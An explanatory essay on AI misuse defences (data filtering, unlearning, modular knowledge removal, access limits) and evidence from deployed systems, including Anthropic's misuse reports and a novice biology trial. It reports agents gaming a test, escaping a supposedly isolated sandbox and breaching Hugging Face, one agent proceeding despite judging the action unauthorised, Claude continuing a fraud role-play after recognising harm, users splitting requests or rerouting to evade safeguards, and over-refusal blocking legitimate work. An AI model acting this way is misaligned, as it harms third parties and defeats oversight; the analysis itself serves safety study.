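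Outsiders know little about how much developers filter their training data. OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, particularly hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data for its 2025 open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies could certainly do this kind of work but "are incredibly secretive" about it.

### Why ignorance suits some harms better than others

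Other researchers have filtered toxic language out of training data, and the resulting models sometimes resisted attacks less well than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they appear in few documents, but works less well on tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, because these don't depend on precise facts. They also speculate that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

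If they are right, filtering is mainly a defence against misuse that requires specialist knowledge. It does little to prevent unintended harm. For example, an office assistant that pays a bill twice didn't learn that error from a particular document that a blocklist could have caught.

Filtering can create unintended harm, because a model may still answer questions about a subject removed from its training data, and answer them wrongly. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Another answered a question about dry lips by suggesting cancer. A developer who removes a subject therefore also has to train the model to decline questions about it.

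Rathi and Radford found it easier than expected to train filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removed both subjects could hardly teach the model different rules for each.

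Besides filtering the training data, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biological documents to include errors, then added the results to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on a multiple-choice test.

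### Unlearning after training

Filtering has to happen before training, and a developer who notices a mistake afterwards has to train the model again. Unlearning is much cheaper because it starts from the finished model. In a common method, called RMU, the developer trains the model a little further on two sets of text, one forbidden and one permitted. In simplified form, the training minimises

‖*h*(forbidden) − *r*‖² + *α* × ‖*h*(permitted) − *h*₀(permitted)‖²

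where *h* is the model's internal activity as it reads the text, *h*₀ is what that activity was before unlearning, *r* is a random pattern and *α* sets how much weight to give to preserving permitted subjects. Forbidden text comes to produce noise inside the model, while permitted text produces much the same activity as before.

Unlearning can look better than filtering straight after training. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model was initially far worse at predicting medical text than their filtered models. But it improved almost immediately when they trained it on medicine, while the filtered models improved gradually. The most likely explanation is that unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge that is still in the model. A developer who tests a model only right after unlearning will therefore overestimate the protection.

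The block can also fail without an attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. Circuit-breaking, a related method that scrambles the internal activity that harmful text produces, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change.

Unlike filtering, circuit-breaking stopped models from answering biological questions even when the researchers supplied the answer in the text. Models with both protections withstood the widest range of attacks, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

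### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data withholds it from every user, including vaccine researchers. Training one model for the public and another for each group of specialists would solve this, but it would cost far too much at the scale of current frontier models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that stores knowledge of each dangerous subject in a removable part of a single model.

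They add small modules to every layer of the network, one for each subject. A layer's output is then

core(*x*) + *m*₁ × virology(*x*) + *m*₂ × cybersecurity(*x*) + …

where *x* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the developer can delete it later. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible combinations.

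Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic. They scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to predict the same stories equally well. On topics they left on, GRAM averaged 0.95 and separately filtered models averaged 0.96. On one topic they switched off, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65.

The last two figures show that a model trained without stories on the topic still did as well as an ordinary model about two-thirds of the way through training, because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories. The same could happen with virology, which shares a great deal with ordinary biology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

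The researchers then trained models on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Switching off a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and the removal withstood a small amount of further training about equally well. When some of the specialist text was unlabeled, GRAM removed the knowledge much better than filtering, which matters because no developer can label everything correctly. The results held for models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

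Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they could help somebody with a task. They tested further training with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### What happens when anyone can download the model

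Access limits work only while the developer runs the model. Once people can run it on their own computers, they no longer have to pass identity checks or worry about losing an account.

They can also alter the model. RAND tested several open-weight models and found their abilities comparable to those of frontier models. Steph Guerra, who led the work, described removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". She was speaking of safeguards that make a model refuse certain questions but leave its knowledge intact. Her finding therefore doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models lacked the knowledge. Guerra doubts that developers will ever make tamper-proof safeguards, and she points out that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

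Few developers seem to check for this before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

Filtering is therefore the restriction best suited to open-weight models, but developers have to do it before they know exactly what the finished model can do. The developer of a closed model can test it before deciding who gets access.

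### When restriction is worth the cost

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) discusses when developers and governments should restrict an AI capability. It divides misuse into a chain of steps: someone acquires the ability to do harm, uses it, and causes harm, and then society responds. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene late in the chain, because more is known by then. For example, a developer who sees only a question about breaking into a network can't tell whether it came from an attacker or from the network's own security staff.

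Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting a capability is justified when later measures to prevent harm aren't good enough, the potential harm is large, and misuse can be restricted without much affecting legitimate use. Nuclear weapons illustrate the first condition, because they are so difficult to defend against that governments try to stop others from acquiring them. Scam emails fail the last condition, because a request for one can look just like a request for a marketing email. Anderljung and Hazell instead suggest recording suspicious requests and investigating the users who make them repeatedly.

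To weigh the benefit against the cost, they multiply two ratios. The first compares the total harm of misuse with the total value of legitimate use. The second compares how strongly the restriction affects each of them:

(misuses × average harm) / (uses × average value) × (share of misuses caught × effect on them) / (share of uses caught × effect on them)

A result above 1 means that the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Suppose one request in 10,000 to a biology assistant is misuse, and the average misuse does 5,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The first ratio, total harm from misuse to total good from ordinary use, is then about 0.5. If a filter blocks 90% of misuse and 3% of legitimate requests, the second ratio is 90 to 3, or 30. Multiplying the two ratios gives 15, so the filter is well worth having. A ban on all detailed virology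 that blocks 95% of misuse and 60% of legitimate requests isn't worth having, because its result is only about 0.8.

The answer depends heavily on how harmful misuse is, which nobody knows. If misuse were twice as harmful, the ban would score 1.6 and seem justified compared with doing nothing. Compared with the filter, the ban blocks another 5% of misuse but also another 57% of legitimate requests, so it would be worthwhile only if the average misuse did about 114,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request did good. That ratio is easily possible for a request that leads to a pandemic, which is why people who agree on the formula can still disagree about restrictions on biology.

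Anderljung and Hazell consider only deliberate misuse, so their formula leaves out accidents. It also assumes somebody has identified the dangerous ability, and they admit that assessments before release won't find every such ability.

### What legitimate researchers lose

The 60% in that example would fall mostly on biologists. Broad limits on biological questions, such as those in recent Claude models, can stop scientists from getting help with protective work such as designing a vaccine. Scientists may also stop asking after a few refusals, and a count of blocked requests wouldn't include the questions they never ask.

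*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a test for this kind of over-refusal. It includes 144 harmless prompts that come close to risky subjects, which a model should always answer. Another category contains questions that a model should answer for verified researchers but not for the public. SecureBio ran the test on 52 models from 10 developers. On the prompts that models should decline, refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points, so developers don't agree on what a model should refuse.

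Safeguards that fail to prevent a cyberattack can still hinder the victim's investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate using advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the models' safeguards mistook the investigation for an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

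Guerra proposes managed access, in which somebody defines who counts as a legitimate user and gives those people the most powerful tools. She cites the rules for human genome data, which protect privacy without preventing research. Well-connected institutions would probably qualify most easily, as with the Paraphrase Project's withheld data.

Access limits also work better against some attackers than others. RAND (2026) suggests that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with few resources, whereas the cost of an attack or the risk of getting caught is more likely to deter a state programme. Only three of the nine measures in RAND's biosecurity strategy restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. The others include screening purchases, monitoring how people use models, and responding quickly to outbreaks.

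### Giving defenders a head start

Staged access combines restriction with the other approaches. If a developer's tests show that a new model could exploit weaknesses in other people's systems, the developer gives it to defenders first, so that they have time to find and fix those weaknesses before access widens. The defenders use the model for much of the searching, but people decide what to repair.

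Anthropic took this approach with Project Glasswing in April 2026. In September, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, which shows that a developer can restrict particular functions instead of a whole model. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme applies the idea to biology. GPT-Red is an extreme case because only OpenAI can use it.

Giving defenders a head start suits software because, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, a system that can find and exploit a flaw can also help defenders detect and patch it. A few months' head start would do less against a new pathogen, because a vaccine can't be distributed as easily as a software patch.

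A long list of flaws is the easiest result to announce, but it says little about safety. Suppose defenders find 1,000 serious flaws, write fixes for 900 of them, and 60% of the affected users install each fix. Only 54% of the original exposure has gone:

0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts the 40% of users who haven't installed it at greater risk. A better measure would be how many important systems are still vulnerable when attackers get a comparable model.

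Rivals may soon release open-weight equivalents of restricted models. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to twelve months. CBS News reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, now says its open-weight Kimi K3 outperforms some frontier closed models in certain categories. A developer can decide when to release its own model but not when a rival releases an equivalent, so a head start most helps defenders who can act immediately.

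Choosing which defenders get access is also difficult. Large technology companies are easy to vet and have staff to repair the flaws they find. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the help more but be harder to include. Hugging Face's experience suggests that a list made in advance will miss some people who suddenly need access. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Emergency access for attack victims would meet some of that need without releasing the weights to everyone.

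The table compares these approaches with models examining themselves and with human red-teaming. It lists the three kinds of restriction separately because they offer very different protection once anyone can download the weights.

| Approach | What someone must know beforehand | Cost | Main way of failing | Does the protection survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-examination by models | What counts as harm, and how to recognise a successful attack | Mostly computing power; each extra attack is cheap | The tester shares the model's blind spots, or the model omits a weakness | Poorly: users can undo trained refusals cheaply and ignore external filters |
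| Human red-teaming | The goal, and the expertise needed to judge success | Specialists' time, and more of it after each update | Testers run out of time or don't know what to look for | Poorly, because it usually leads to the same kinds of fix |
| Filtering training data | Which knowledge is dangerous, and which texts teach it | Little computing power, but correcting a mistake means training again | The filter misses something, or a user supplies the missing knowledge | Largely, against a limited amount of further training |
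| Unlearning | Which knowledge is dangerous | Low, because it starts from a finished model | The knowledge returns after a little further training | Barely |
| Limits on access | Which abilities are dangerous, and whom to trust with them | Vetting, monitoring and lost legitimate use | The wrong person gets in, or a defender can't | No |

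## Evidence from deployed systems and from a laboratory trial

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it and compare the misuse it expected with the misuse that occurs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, in these cases without permission. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

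Few of those headings would have surprised anyone in 2023, although models tend to underplay harms such as fraud and disinformation when they write harm lists. The details are much harder to foresee, and Anthropic wouldn't have known to look for the following scheme just from seeing "scams" on a list. One China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks. The studio also hired people for the video calls that Claude couldn't make, so that suspicious users would see a real person.

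### Five cases in biology

Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions and doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

| Research | Claude's part | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | None in the blocked application; later, editing the project's written work | Blocked the application |
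| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | Let it through, because the project aimed to weaken the virus |
| Catalogue of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Helped to develop the catalogue | Mostly let it through |
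| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the projects and co-wrote progress reports | Mostly let it through |

Anthropic built its biological classifier to stop novices from getting information that would help them make known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, which implies a forecast about who would misuse the system and how. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who similarly said the chief threat was that AI would make weapons easier to develop for less-skilled people and states. But the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and two of them were designing new compounds that no list of known weapons would include. The classifier let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices.

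Anthropic found these cases partly by looking where scientists would be, so they don't show that the forecast was wrong. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. A novice working alone wouldn't turn up in that search. In the same week, Google reported a case closer to the expected one, in which somebody had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026).

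The fear about less-skilled people looks better founded in hacking. Anthropic found individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that how well they orchestrate their attacks matters more.

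Models played a fairly narrow part in finding this misuse. Safeguard classifiers flagged or blocked suspicious requests, and Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigated who was behind them. The team's findings then informed new classifiers, including a set for weapons development and high-yield explosives. This process is much like automated red-teaming, except that the attacks come from real attackers.

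### What the grant application couldn't show

In May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks or months of pain and fever. Such research could lead to better vaccines or make the virus more dangerous, and the text of the application fits both purposes.

Anthropic investigated further because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the experiments at a military research institute. The investigators then found that the request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their location. The platform's developer had also arranged for a competitor's model to answer whatever Claude refused. Later documents from the project described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, although the original plan was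 to enhance it.

These facts justify suspicion but don't establish intent. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson collects other experts' reactions. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said nobody could determine from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, institution and funding, and whether the country has such a programme. Kristian Andersen, a biologist, called the research "just basic research". Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, objects that none of the experts mentioned that the researchers had hidden who they were.

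Concealment is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in those countries. A scientist there has to disguise their location to use it at all, whatever they study. The value of a clue depends on how much more common it is among weapons researchers than among everyone else. If the clues are independent,

odds after = odds before × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2

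Suppose, using invented numbers, that one virology account in 10,000 serves a weapons programme. Compared with other virology accounts, these accounts are 20 times as likely to have links to a military institute and 10 times as likely to disguise their location. An account with both features then has odds of about 1 in 50 of serving a weapons programme. But if every user in the country disguises their location, the disguise is equally common in both groups and the odds are only about 1 in 500. Either figure would be a good reason to investigate, but would not justify calling someone a weapons developer.

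Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually can't make this kind of judgement, because whether an answer is harmful depends on what the user does with it, and the model doesn't see that. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist asks would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping one. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, and that red-teaming should give early warning of what attackers will be able to do. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the purpose.

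The dating apps support most of this argument. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation revealed the fraud or the charges. But in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway. More context wouldn't have fixed that failure, which fits the reply in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

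Monitoring whole accounts can supply some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is much easier than judging one request at a time, since an investigator can read hundreds of queries together and may be able to link them to a real attack. For example, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less reliable when he split the work into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions. An investigator who read those sessions together would have a better chance of seeing what he was building.

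However, an account's history can mix the work of several people. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some of the chikungunya platform's traffic went through a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic concludes that it will need to verify users and their institutions, and keep some data, before it can safely offer its strongest biological abilities. That would give the company a good deal of influence over science. One academic quoted by Wain-Hobson worries that companies like Anthropic could decide which research is too dangerous and shut it down.

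### A trial with novices

None of these cases shows how much Claude helped. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical assistance, but it doesn't know what the researcher would have achieved without Claude. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist also quoted by Wain-Hobson, thinks scientists could have done everything in the examples without AI, but that AI brings such work within reach of more people.

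A randomised trial can directly test whether models help novices do dangerous laboratory work by comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

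Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Because so few people succeeded, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model after seeing the data. They estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a more than twofold improvement. People with models also got further on unfinished work, and more of them than of the people without models completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

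The trial is unusually useful for this subject because experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had recorded forecasts of its results. They expected 27% of the group with models and 12% of the other group to finish, or about 21 and 9 people. In fact, 4 people with models and 5 in the other group finished. The shortfall in the group with models is far too large to be chance, but the shortfall in the other group could easily be.

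The forecasters also expected models to make success 27/12 = 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio lies inside the trial's interval. They were clearly wrong about how often a novice with a model would succeed. A developer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs both the ratio and the success rate, because doubling a tiny chance of success matters less than doubling a large one.

The results are also evidence against forecasting misuse from test scores alone. Language models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, but the novices had trouble getting correct answers from the models and may not have recognised the wrong ones. On one task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody perform them.

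These findings apply to the models of mid-2025. Participants mostly used the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI o3 generation, with GPT-5 available only for the last part of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models designed for biology have since appeared and people are getting better at using AI. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current ones.

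The trial favored the models in one respect, since it used them without safety classifiers. It also spared participants the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It did not test the kind of people in Anthropic's five cases. A model might help a trained virologist more than a novice, because the virologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. It might also help the virologist less, because they may already know most of what it can offer. Finding out would take another trial, and this one appeared six months after its last session, when the models it tested were already old.

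### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no one had asked them to. This unintended harm came from testing, not from a released product. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

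The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents had already obtained the answer by cheating but kept going because they had read that the test also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It used a setting that only simulates the result whenever it issued a destructive command to the cloud service.

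OpenAI knew that models sometimes cheat on tests and had invested heavily in detecting this, but it hadn't understood what would happen if agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate. The agents left messages for one another, divided the work and adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated because it thought the action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Several others refused to take part.

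People at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, so some of the failure had little to do with foresight. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A security alert followed on 27 June, Axios reports, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. A perfect list of possible harms wouldn't have helped much if nobody had connected it to what these people were seeing.

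OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. Agents learned to probe their surroundings for another way to finish a task when the permitted tools didn't work, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the protections it gives customers. When it later tested the model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on the setting, in an area where they thought their argument was weaker.

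OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its test systems and paused some training. It now requires a monitor to read the reasoning of its more capable models during training or testing with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New training rewards a model for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping, instead of finding a way around the rules. OpenAI is also investing in using its own models to attack its test environments continuously, which extends automated red-teaming from the models to the systems they run in.

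OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This may be true, but the company improved its monitoring during the investigation, using what it learned from this incident. A fairer test would use an incident the monitor's designers had never seen. OpenAI expects that future incidents may look different.

### What the records leave out

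Developers decide what to publish. Anthropic says its case studies are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical, so readers can't use them to work out which kinds of misuse are most common. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything about the incident. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general had written to ask for more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

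Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's account because Hugging Face had its own records and published its own analysis, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour independently. The biology cases have no comparable outside records or investigations. Only Anthropic holds the conversations, and because it withheld the names, Koblentz can't look up the publications and funding he would need to judge the cases.

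Undetected misuse is harder still to measure. Anthropic's figure of 35 research efforts comes without an estimate of how many its search missed. A developer could make a rough estimate by running two independent searches and comparing them:

estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) / found by both

If classifiers found 40 cases and investigators found 30, with 20 on both lists, the estimated total would be 60. The two searches together would have found 50, leaving about 10 undetected. The true number would be higher if careful users escaped both searches by making every request look harmless.

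Prevented misuse is also hard to count. A blocked request might have come from someone who then gave up, someone who would have failed anyway, or a vaccine researcher. Other users go elsewhere. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May, and the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models and added a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of that code because the developer had described the job as fixing over-refusal. If the change works, those questions will stop appearing in Anthropic's records while the research continues.
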